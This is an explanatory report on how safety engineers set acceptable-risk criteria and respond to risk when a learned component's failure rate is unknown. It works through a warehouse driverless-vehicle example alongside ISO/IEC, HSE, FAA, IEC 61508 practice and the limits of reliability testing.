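# Accepting, avoiding or mitigating risk when an AI component's failure likelihood is uncertain

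## Hazard, risk and the responses open to a decision-maker

Safety engineers try to keep technical systems from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. They rarely aim for a machine that can do no harm, because few useful machines are harmless. They list the ways a system could hurt someone, estimate how bad and how likely each is, and compare the result with the level of risk that the people responsible consider acceptable. The system can go into use if the estimate falls within that level. Otherwise, the engineers change something and estimate again.

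The scheme requires a likelihood, but for a learned component (one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit rules), that figure is often missing or has little evidence behind it. Someone must still decide whether to put the system into use.

Suppose a warehouse runs a fleet of driverless vehicles that carry goods between the shelves and the loading bays, on a floor where people also work. Each vehicle has a camera and a learned detector (a neural network trained on pictures of people), and it brakes when the detector reports a person ahead. Across the fleet, a person enters a vehicle's path 10,000 times a year. Assume that whenever the detector misses someone, the vehicle hits and injures them. This overstates the harm, since some people would jump clear, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

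### What the terms mean

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In the warehouse, the hazard is a heavy vehicle moving where people walk. The detector's failure is a hazardous event, which is an event that can cause harm. The distinction matters because a vehicle with a perfect detector and worn brakes could still run someone over.

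Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) objects that AI literature often uses "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. In one example, the hazard is a language model that produces text biased against some groups. The risk is that hazard together with its severity, graded "critical", and its likelihood, graded "occasional".

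ISO/IEC split the probability of harm into three elements: how often people meet the hazard, whether the hazardous event then occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. They state only that the probability is a function of these three. The simplest such function multiplies them, and it fits the warehouse:

expected injuries per year = N × p × a

Here N is the number of times a year that a person enters a vehicle's path, p is the average chance that the detector misses that person, and a is the chance that the person then fails to get clear. N is 10,000 and a is 1 under the assumption above, so the fleet would injure an average of 10,000p people a year. Engineers call p the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a component fails when it is needed.

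Risk evaluation means comparing an estimated risk with the criteria for acceptable risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a product they would call safe can still hurt people. They think the word "safety" misleads the public, so they prefer that manufacturers sell "protective helmets" rather than "safety helmets".

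Another family of standards defines risk more broadly, and includes ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), where risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", whether welcome or unwelcome. (A third edition is at the committee-draft stage.) On this definition, the warehouse operator's risks include late orders, a lawsuit, and the chance that the vehicles save more money than planned. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers manage the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, takes the order of its stages from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for their content, because it focuses on protecting people. This report has the same focus, so from here on risk means the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood.

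### The loop

Guide 51 sets out a procedure that engineers repeat for each hazard. With the estimate split into its two halves, it runs like this:

1. **Identify the hazards.** ISO/IEC start with the people and the use. The warehouse has trained pickers, but also cleaners, visiting lorry drivers, and the employee who takes the vehicle lane as a short cut because it is quicker. That last case is reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the analysis has to include it. The hazards themselves can arise at any stage from installation to disposal: a collision on the floor, a battery fire at the charging point, a vehicle that starts up while a technician has an arm inside it.
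2. **Estimate the severity.** For a collision, the answer depends mostly on the vehicle's mass and speed.
3. **Estimate the likelihood.** This takes a count of how often people and vehicles meet, and a figure for how often the vehicle then fails to stop.
4. **Compare the result with the risk acceptance criterion**, which is the rule, numerical or qualitative, for judging whether a risk is acceptable.
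5. **Accept the risk or reduce it.** ISO/IEC rank the ways of reducing it. A safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Their reason is practical: a safety property of the design itself is likely to last, whereas guards break or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions.
6. **Estimate again**, with the new measures in place, and return to the comparison.

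Khlaaf's version of steps 2 and 3 uses a grid from an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E. The grid has four grades of severity, numbered from 1 (worst), and five of likelihood, lettered from A (most frequent), so a hazard gets a code such as 2C. Her worksheet has separate columns for the codes before and after mitigation. She would have assessors recalculate the code after every set of measures and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains.

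Step 6 is needed because a measure that reduces one risk can create another. A vehicle that brakes harder, for example, may throw its load onto the person it stopped for. ISO/IEC warn drafters that the new risk may be intolerable. *Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022), India's unchanged adoption of ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, adds that controls do not always have the effect their designers assumed, and that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. These unidentified risks are a problem for the whole scheme, because an estimate covers only the hazards on the list.

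### Why some lists have two responses and others seven

Under Guide 51's procedure, a decision-maker leaves a tolerable risk alone or reduces an intolerable one. Ziosi and colleagues call these two responses acceptance and mitigation. *Risk Treatment and Security Controls*, a guide to information security based on the standard ISO/IEC 27005, lists four options: modify the risk, retain it, avoid it or share it. The ISO vocabulary in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists seven.

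| Option in ISO's vocabulary | What it could mean in the warehouse | Name from here on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not starting the activity, or stopping it | Cancel the driverless fleet | Avoidance |
| Removing the source of the risk | Redesign the site so that it needs no vehicles | Avoidance |
| Changing the likelihood | Fence off most of the places where people cross | Mitigation |
| Changing the consequences | Lower the top speed, fit soft bumpers | Mitigation |
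| Sharing the risk with another party | Buy liability insurance | Transfer |
| Retaining the risk by informed decision | A manager with the authority to do so signs for it | Acceptance |
| Taking or increasing risk to pursue an opportunity | Run more vehicles to ship more orders | Acceptance, of a larger risk |

The two senses of risk account for most of the difference. A company considering its own objectives has good reason to count insurance as a response, because the insurer bears part of the loss. It may also have good reason to take more risk if the likely gain is large enough. Neither option helps under Guide 51, where the question is how much harm the product will do and whether that harm is tolerable.

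Transfer shows this most plainly. With an insurance policy in place, the fleet still injures 10,000p people a year. The policy changes who pays for the injuries and does nothing to prevent them. An insurer might refuse to cover the site until the operator puts up fences, and that could prevent a good many, but then the fences are the mitigation and the policy is only the reason for building them. (The insurer would also like to know p, in order to set the premium.)

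Avoidance is harder to classify. ISO/IEC count the elimination of a hazard among their risk reduction measures, and avoidance can reasonably be treated as reduction continued until the hazard is gone. Suppose the operator fences off 99 of every 100 crossings. N falls from 10,000 to 100, and the expected injuries fall from 10,000p to 100p a year. If the operator removes the vehicles instead, both N and the injuries fall to zero. Arithmetically, the two measures differ only in how far they reduce N, so a text that lists two responses can leave out avoidance without losing anything of substance.

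There is still a good reason to keep avoidance separate when p is unknown. It is the only response in the table for which an engineer can state the remaining risk from this hazard without any figure for the detector. Fencing makes the risk a hundred times smaller, but the remaining risk is still unknown because p is unknown. Removing the vehicles reduces the risk from this hazard to zero whatever the value of p, although the goods still have to move, and forklifts with human drivers also hit people.

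Sources differ on what "mitigation" means. OPSS, the British government's Office for Product Safety and Standards, uses it in a 2021 lexicon for actions that can limit the harm when a risk is realised, though they do not usually eliminate it. This would include soft bumpers but apparently not a better detector. Ziosi and colleagues use the word for anything that lowers either the likelihood or the severity of harm, and explicitly exclude transfer and acceptance. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how tests of language models can mislead their users, defines risk mitigation as "accepting, avoiding, reducing, sharing, or transferring risk". Under that definition, a manager who accepts a risk and takes no further action has mitigated it. The paper departs from this definition in the next passage, where its mitigations are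 measures that reduce likelihood or severity.

From here on, mitigation means any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm while the hazard remains. Avoidance means removing the hazard, or not building, deploying or using the system that creates it. Acceptance means that someone with the authority to decide chooses to proceed with a known residual risk.

Under these definitions, mitigation always leaves some risk, which the loop sends back for evaluation. The process ends only when someone accepts the remaining risk or chooses avoidance, so "accept or mitigate" is a slightly misleading description of the choice. Accepted risks are still subject to monitoring and review in ISO's vocabulary.

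### Where the warehouse gets stuck

The warehouse operator can complete most of the loop without special trouble, but its safety team cannot find a value for p, the likelihood that the AI component fails. The team can walk the floor and list the hazards, work out how badly a vehicle of a given weight and speed would hurt someone, and count crossings with a camera over each aisle. The operator or a regulator can settle on a criterion, which may well be a number.

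The operator can at least rule out a failure rate of zero. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that designers have to allow for this. The range of possible rates is still wide. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, the fleet injures ten people a year. If it misses one in 100,000, there is an injury every ten years on average, and at one in a million, every hundred years. Few operators would knowingly run the fleet at the first rate, but many might at the last.

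Khlaaf calls determining failure probabilities for AI-based systems an open problem, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. ISO's definition of likelihood allows subjective and qualitative judgement, so the lack of a measured rate need not stop the loop at step 3. Where data are scarce, OPSS asks for an expert's estimate, the reasons for it and a statement of how uncertain it is. For the warehouse, an honest range might have to run from ten injuries a year to one in a century, and if the criterion fell within that range, the decision-maker could not tell whether the risk met it.

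## How an acceptable level of risk is set and applied

The warehouse operator needs a criterion to judge any estimate of p. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criterion in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has estimated a risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether developers of general-purpose AI models could use the kind of limit that older industries use. They point out that a company that has already seen its estimate has a strong incentive to find it acceptable. This is a reason to set the limit first, although the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate.

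Koessler and colleagues find that when regulators set a risk threshold, it is very rarely qualitative. A qualitative threshold might, for example, require the operator to use the best available technology or to get the consent of the people exposed.

### A fixed limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, limits the probability of a failure condition according to its severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classifies a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a condition must be on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The limit is one in ten million for a condition that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for a condition that might cause lesser injuries.

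The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all such failures together. Checking the total over every failure condition proved onerous, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic ones, and gave each an equal share:

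10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

All three factors are round guesses. The FAA keeps the result because aircraft designed under it have been acceptably safe in service, which is a better justification than the derivation. It also does not rely on the number alone. It rejects a calculated probability below the limit if experience shows that the failure can happen, and it allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe. If warehouse collisions killed several people at a time, that second rule would disqualify the vehicle at any value of p, because a single missed detection can cause a collision. Too many factors affect evacuation equipment for anyone to determine a probability, so the FAA asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

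### Two limits and a duty in between

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sets two limits on the risk to any one person. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three bands.

| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them | Change the activity or stop it, barring exceptional reasons |
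| Tolerable | Between the limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most industrial risks therefore fall in the middle band, where the operator's main obligation is to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

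The English case *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949) settled what "reasonably practicable" means. An employer must weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. It may leave out a safety measure only if it proves that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Suppose a hundred people work on the warehouse floor, and a fence would cut each person's yearly risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The fence would prevent 0.005 deaths a year. HSE valued the prevention of a death at about £1 million in 2001 prices, so the benefit is worth £5,000 a year, or £50,000 over ten years before discounting. A fence that cost £60,000 would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but the operator would still have to build it, because £60,000 is not grossly more than £50,000. The operator could refuse to build one that cost £5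 million. HSE gives no multiplier to mark the boundary and expects the degree of bias towards safety to be argued case by case, but it treats the employer's ability to afford the measure as irrelevant.

Koessler and colleagues cite critics who say that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. It is vague, since nobody could tell from HSE's text whether a £300,000 fence is compulsory, but in practice employers seldom weigh cost against risk themselves. HSE starts from established good practice, whatever the risk estimate, and assumes that the people who agreed the practice got that balance right. It also recognises that new or poorly studied hazards may have no established practice.

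A learned detector may well be such a case, so the operator has to return to the calculation, which needs p. The fence that closes off 99 of every 100 crossings prevents 9.9 injuries a year if the detector misses one person in 1,000, but only about one a century if the detector misses one in a million. An operator who does not know the miss rate cannot work out how much the fence is worth.

### Comparison with an existing system

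French railway practice requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable system already in service. The principle is usually translated as "globally at least equivalent", and it allows the new system to be less safe in one respect if it makes up for this in others. Its appeal is that nobody has to decide from first principles how many injuries are tolerable, because people already tolerate the old system.

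If human-driven forklifts on the same floor injured one person every five years, and the new vehicles meet people just as often, the detector could miss at most 0.2 / 10,000, or one person in 50,000. This gives the operator a usable requirement based on an accident book.

The car industry has a version of this criterion, positive risk balance, which requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise made it their main criterion in public statements about safety. The paper objects to using it as the sole criterion, partly because a fair baseline is hard to find. The forklift record has the same weakness. If the forklifts worked only by day, or if people kept clear of them because they were loud, the record comes from different conditions than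 the new vehicles will face.

An acceptable level of risk has been easier to set for driver-assistance features than for driverless systems. The driver can overrule the feature, so ordinary human driving is a natural reference for accepted risk, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core*, a proposal for making risk explicit in automated driving. Without a driver, that reference no longer applies, and no agreed level has replaced it. A 2022 European Union regulation leaves manufacturers of automated driving systems to define the acceptance criteria.

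### Accidents with many victims

An accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years causes 0.01 deaths a year on average, the same as an accident that kills one person once a century. Few people regard the two as equally bad. A limit on each individual's risk does not distinguish between them either, because everyone near a chemical plant can face a tiny personal risk even if an accident there could kill hundreds at once.

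Regulators plot how often accidents might kill N or more people against N. This F-N curve, with F for frequency, has to stay below a limit. HSE gives one point on that limit. For a single major industrial site, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If the limit is a line that falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in N, an accident killing 500 or more would be intolerable above one in 50,000 a year. A steeper line would express a stronger aversion to large disasters, and choosing the slope is a value judgement.

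HSE took the figure from studies of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The warehouse vehicles would hit people one at a time, so the limit matters little for the detector, though it might matter for a battery fire in a crowded building.

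### The risk matrix and its critics

Many organisations use a risk matrix to rate each hazard instead of calculating the risk. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood and severity, like the military one that Khlaaf uses. A matrix for the warehouse might measure severity by the working days a victim loses to one accident. The bands and ratings here are invented.

| | Minor (1 to 10 days) | Moderate (10 to 100 days) | Severe (100 to 1,000 days) |
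| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Frequent** (1 to 10 a year) | Medium | High | High |
| **Occasional** (0.1 to 1 a year) | Low | Medium | High |
| **Rare** (0.01 to 0.1 a year) | Low | Low | Medium |

The operator then sets a rule for each rating. For instance, a High risk stops the project and a Medium risk needs further measures. The coloured grid is quick to fill in and easy to show to a board.

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticized the method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). His first objection is that a matrix gives the same rating to very different risks. For example, an accident that happens 0.12 times a year and causes a loss of 12 days is rated Medium, with an expected loss of about 1.4 days a year. An accident that happens 0.9 times a year and causes a loss of 90 days is also rated Medium, although its expected loss is 81 days a year, more than fifty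 times as much.

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. An accident with a frequency of 0.12 a year and a loss of 120 days rates High, although its expected loss is only 14.4 days a year. The 81-day risk is still Medium, so an operator that spends its safety budget on the highest-rated risks first deals with the smaller risk before the larger one.

Such reversals are most common where frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, as in many workplaces. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5, and every hazard's two scores add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 rates Medium because one score is in the upper half, but its risk, likelihood times severity, is only 0.09. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 rates Low, though its risk is 0.14. In this example, every Medium hazard carries less risk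 than every Low one. Cox calls a matrix "worse than useless" in such conditions because ranking the hazards at random would produce fewer mistakes.

His remaining complaint is that the inputs depend on judgement. A collision may bruise someone or kill them, so the assessor has to decide which severity column it belongs in, and another assessor may reasonably choose a different one. The finished grid doesn't record that decision. Some organisations add to the false precision by numbering the rows and columns and multiplying them, so that "likelihood 3, severity 4" becomes a risk of 12. The numbers are only ranks, so a score of 12 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 6.

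Defenders of the matrix reply that it is a tool for screening and discussion, and that the realistic alternative in most organisations is unaided opinion rather than a full calculation. They also argue that if an estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, narrower bands would imply more precision than the data support. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abandoning them, and proposes rules for drawing a better grid, including that every High risk should exceed every Low one. The warehouse matrix meets this rule because no Low cell contains an expected loss above 10 days a year and no High cell contains one below it. Its remaining mistakes all involve the Medium cells.

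The defence is fair when the matrix is used to choose which hazards to examine more closely. It is much weaker when the rating is the final decision. For the learned detector, the matrix hardly helps even with screening, because the possible injury rates, from ten a year to one a century, cover all three rows. A collision of moderate severity could therefore be rated Low, Medium or High.

### From a limit for the site to a requirement for the detector

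Suppose the operator and the regulator agree that the vehicles may injure 0.01 people a year, or one a century. With 10,000 encounters a year, and the earlier assumption that every missed stop injures someone, the requirement follows by division:

p ≤ 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001

The vehicles are allowed to miss at most one stop in a million encounters, a limit twenty times stricter than the one based on the comparison with forklifts. This allowance covers the whole chain from camera to brakes, so giving all of it to the detector assumes that nothing else ever fails. If half of it were reserved for brake failures, the detector could miss only one person in two million.

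The limit can also be compared with the British bands. If a hundred people share the risk equally and one injury in ten is fatal, each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in 100,000. This is in the tolerable band, so a British operator that met the requirement would still have to take any further measure that was reasonably practicable.

Engineers often express such requirements as safety integrity levels (SILs), which come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The engineer compares the risk without a safety function to the tolerable risk, and the gap determines how dependable the function has to be. The standard has separate scales for functions that are rarely needed and functions in frequent or continuous use.

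| Level | Chance of dangerous failure on demand, for a rarely needed function | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The warehouse detector has to act 10,000 times a year, so the hourly scale applies. If the fleet has ten vehicles that run day and night, each may have 0.01 / (10 × 8,760) dangerous failures per hour, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 range. The scale for rarely needed functions is meant for something like an emergency shutdown valve, which may not have to act for years. On that scale, one in a million would be ten times stricter than the strictest figure for SIL 4.

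Both calculations describe the same detector, which must be right in 999,999 of every million encounters. This amounts to only SIL 2 because that level counts failures per hour, and each vehicle meets a person only about once in nine hours. A buyer should therefore ask which scale a quoted level uses. The levels also require more than a failure rate. Engineers can calculate the rate for hardware that wears out from data on its parts. To guard against design mistakes, which include a detector having learned the wrong thing, the standard prescribes ways of working.

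Car makers use a related scheme, the automotive safety integrity levels of the standard ISO 26262. An engineer grades each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the driving situation arises, and by how well the driver or others could control the outcome. These grades determine the level, which determines the measures to apply. Salem and colleagues note that ISO 26262 never states the acceptance criterion behind the levels, or how much risk reduction they should achieve. Readers have to trust that the measures suffice. Experience supports that trust for conventional cars, but there is much less experience with driverless vehicles.

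They also prefer IEC 61508 because it separates two properties that the automotive levels combine. Risk reduction is how much a safety function lowers the risk when it works, and integrity is the probability that it works. A detector that never missed anyone would have perfect integrity, but it would reduce the risk very little if the brakes were too weak to stop the vehicle in time.

### One hazard at a time, or all of them together

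The limit of 0.01 injuries a year applies only to collisions caused by missed stops, which are one of the warehouse's many hazards. If the warehouse had fifty hazards and each just met the same limit, there would be one injury every two years on average, even though every hazard was listed as acceptable in the assessment.

Koopman and Widen write that car engineers normally treat each hazard in turn and deem the vehicle safe when they reach the end of the list. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, bases acceptability on the vehicle as a whole and highly recommends adding up the risks. The aviation limit applies to one failure condition at a time, but regulators derived it from a maximum total risk. It keeps the total within that maximum only if an aircraft has no more than about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions.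 With a thousand, each just meeting its limit, the total would be ten times too high.

Adding up the risks from listed hazards still omits the risk from hazards that are not on the list. HSE expects employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, since a duty to address every conceivable hazard would be a large and mostly useless burden. Foreseeable hazards are probably most of the hazards in a factory with guarded machines, but they may not be on a public road. Koopman and Widen collect cases from driverless cars and other automated vehicles, including a robotaxi that stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath, one that tracked the front half of an articulated bus and drove into the back half, and one that got stuck in wet concrete. The San Francisco fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency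 work. Many of those vehicles had not hit anything but were in the way because they had stopped to avoid a crash.

In *Managing Inherent Risk*, a paper on defence systems by automotive engineers, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) distinguish event-level risk, the risk of one specific harm, from aggregated risk, the risk from one or more systems over a longer time and a wider area. Event-level analysis lets engineers divide a large problem into small ones. They argue that open settings require the aggregated measure, because nobody can foresee and treat every event there. A count of injuries includes those from causes nobody predicted, but the systems must operate for long enough before the count can be informative.

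A limit on the total alone is not enough either, because a system with a good overall record may still behave unacceptably in particular conditions. Koopman and Widen call this problem "risk subsidy", since good performance elsewhere offsets the bad. Suppose the warehouse detector meets the target of one miss per million on average but misses one crouching person in 10,000. If one encounter in 200 involves someone crouching, those misses use up only half of the allowance, so the detector can still meet its target. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, acts on such patterns. It can demand a recall over a specific defect, and it has not historically considered whether the vehicle reduces harm on balance. An operator in an open setting therefore has reason to set both a ceiling on total harm, to cover hazards it failed to foresee, and a limit on each known hazard, so that good results elsewhere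 cannot excuse it.

### Who bears the risk and who benefits

None of these criteria follows from engineering alone. HSE sorts regulators' criteria into three pure types. Equity-based criteria give everyone a right to a certain level of protection, in practice by setting a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Utility-based criteria compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. Technology-based criteria demand the best available controls in all circumstances. HSE finds fault with each type when used alone. Equity-based criteria can lead to decisions based on far-fetched worst cases, utility-based criteria set no upper limit on anyone's risk, and strict technology-based criteria might require a furniture factory to be as clean as a pharmaceutical plant. HSE's three-band scheme uses equity-based criteria to set the upper limit and mostly utility-based criteria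 below it, with technology-based criteria contributing throughout.

The scheme also allows a worker to face ten times the risk allowed for a member of the public on whom the risk is imposed "in the wider interest of society". The usual justification is that workers are paid, know something about the danger and could in principle leave. It is debatable how far this holds for a warehouse picker with few other job offers. It hardly applies to a lorry driver from another firm who crosses the floor to get a signature and gains little from the operator's savings on forklift drivers.

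People accept far larger risks when they choose them. The Open University course *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* cites about 100,000 deaths a year from smoking among roughly 12 million British smokers, and raises the question of whether a similar risk from rail travel would be acceptable. That risk is roughly 1 in 120 a year, about eight times HSE's upper limit for workers, and a railway that exposed its regular passengers to it would soon be closed.

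The cause of death also matters. Spackman says in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* that people are well known to fear some causes of early death considerably more than others, and in 2001 HSE valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure. Public resentment can also lead a regulator to act on a risk that is low on average. Gas incidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. They still caused public concern, particularly where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks and left their tenants to bear the danger. HSE responded with firm enforcement, which the average risk alone would not have justified.

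ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, but Braun and colleagues see a gap between those values and any criterion engineers can apply. They add that a risk below the criterion does not guarantee that the public will accept the system. British policy has tried to let the public see the reasoning. In his 1986 report on the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels so that people could react to them. The warehouse operator could likewise show the limit of 0.01 injuries a year to the pickers, cleaners and visiting drivers before adopting it. They would probably ask whether the detector misses some of them more often than others, and an average value of p would not show this, even if it were well established.

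## Why a learned component's failure likelihood is hard to establish

The warehouse operator requires at most one missed stop per million encounters. The obvious way to check this is to run the vehicles with an attendant ready to brake, and count how often the detector misses someone.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the detector handles n encounters without a miss. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses one person in 100 still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 encounters, so a clean run of that length says little. Over 300 encounters, the chance falls to about 5%. Engineers often use that 5% as the cut-off and solve for p:

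(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 0.05 with its sign changed, rounded. The result is the 95% upper bound on p, so called because any detector with a higher miss rate would fail such a test at least 95% of the time. The calculation uses no belief about p from before the test, so it doesn't support the common reading that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

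| Miss rate to rule out | Injuries per year at that rate | Encounters needed without a miss | Time for the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | Under 4 months |
| 1 in 50,000 (the forklift comparison) | 0.2 | 150,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (the agreed limit) | 0.01 | 3,000,000 | 300 years |

Testing can therefore rule out the worst detectors quickly, but confirming that a detector meets the agreed limit would take longer than anyone's career. Most detectors that only just meet the limit would also fail the test. A detector that misses exactly one person in a million has a 5% chance of getting through three million encounters without a miss, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. If the detector misses once, the operator needs about 4.7 million encounters in total to reach the same bound.

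The same arithmetic applies in other industries. To support the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, a test needs three billion hours without one, which would take a thousand aircraft more than 340 years of continuous flight. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the calculation for cars. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than American drivers' 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

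That figure assumes a fleet that never kills anyone. If the cars killed people at the human rate, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate that rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. The injury rate is easier to test because injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths. Roughly four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that a safer vehicle is harder to assess because it produces fewer failures to count.

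### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot feasibly establish very low failure rates for software in general. They considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in ten billion hours on average. With ten copies running side by side, the first failure would take about 114,000 years. Ten thousand copies would shorten the wait to 114 years, but they thought test budgets rarely allow more than ten. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

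Developers repair a program as they test it, so they can fit a reliability growth model, which predicts the latest version's failure rate by extrapolating the decline so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six repairs. On that trend, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

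In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report similarly diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system's total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Their explanation is that faults which cause frequent failures show up first, so later testing has to find the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A learned detector probably improves similarly, since developers notice the common misses first and add pictures of them to the training data.

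A strict requirement can still be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure rate of one in a billion hours gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, requiring that rate of one of them is not excessive. The software may meet the requirement, but nobody can demonstrate this before the aircraft enters service.

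Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written 20 years after they had submitted the original paper, and found its message still valid. In their view, a decision-maker can put the system into use with limited confidence that it meets its requirement, keep it out of use, or relax the requirement, at least for the first years of operation. They regard relaxing the requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and would rather have it made openly than have technical evidence overstated to suggest that the system meets the original requirement.

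### Where testing does work

In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, writes that testing can feasibly establish failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. This requires each kind of test case to come up with the same probability as in real operation.

Such testing succeeded at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, although for a weaker claim than the designers first wanted. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the case in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The requirement in the early 1990s was that the reactor's software-based protection system fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found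 that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be made, could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the new figure on evidence about how the developers had built and analysed the software. Extensive representative testing supported it directly only after the reactor had its licence.

Testing is manageable for a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for 99% confidence, provided that the tests represent real use and the testers recognise every failure.

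The lowest failure rate that testing can verify in practice also depends on how fast a test runs. Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 that other writers attribute to them, because the limit varies with the system and the evidence people can collect about it. Butler and Finelli show that testing could verify an extremely low failure rate if the system received an input only once a month and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls don't meet the first condition because they process ten or more inputs a second.

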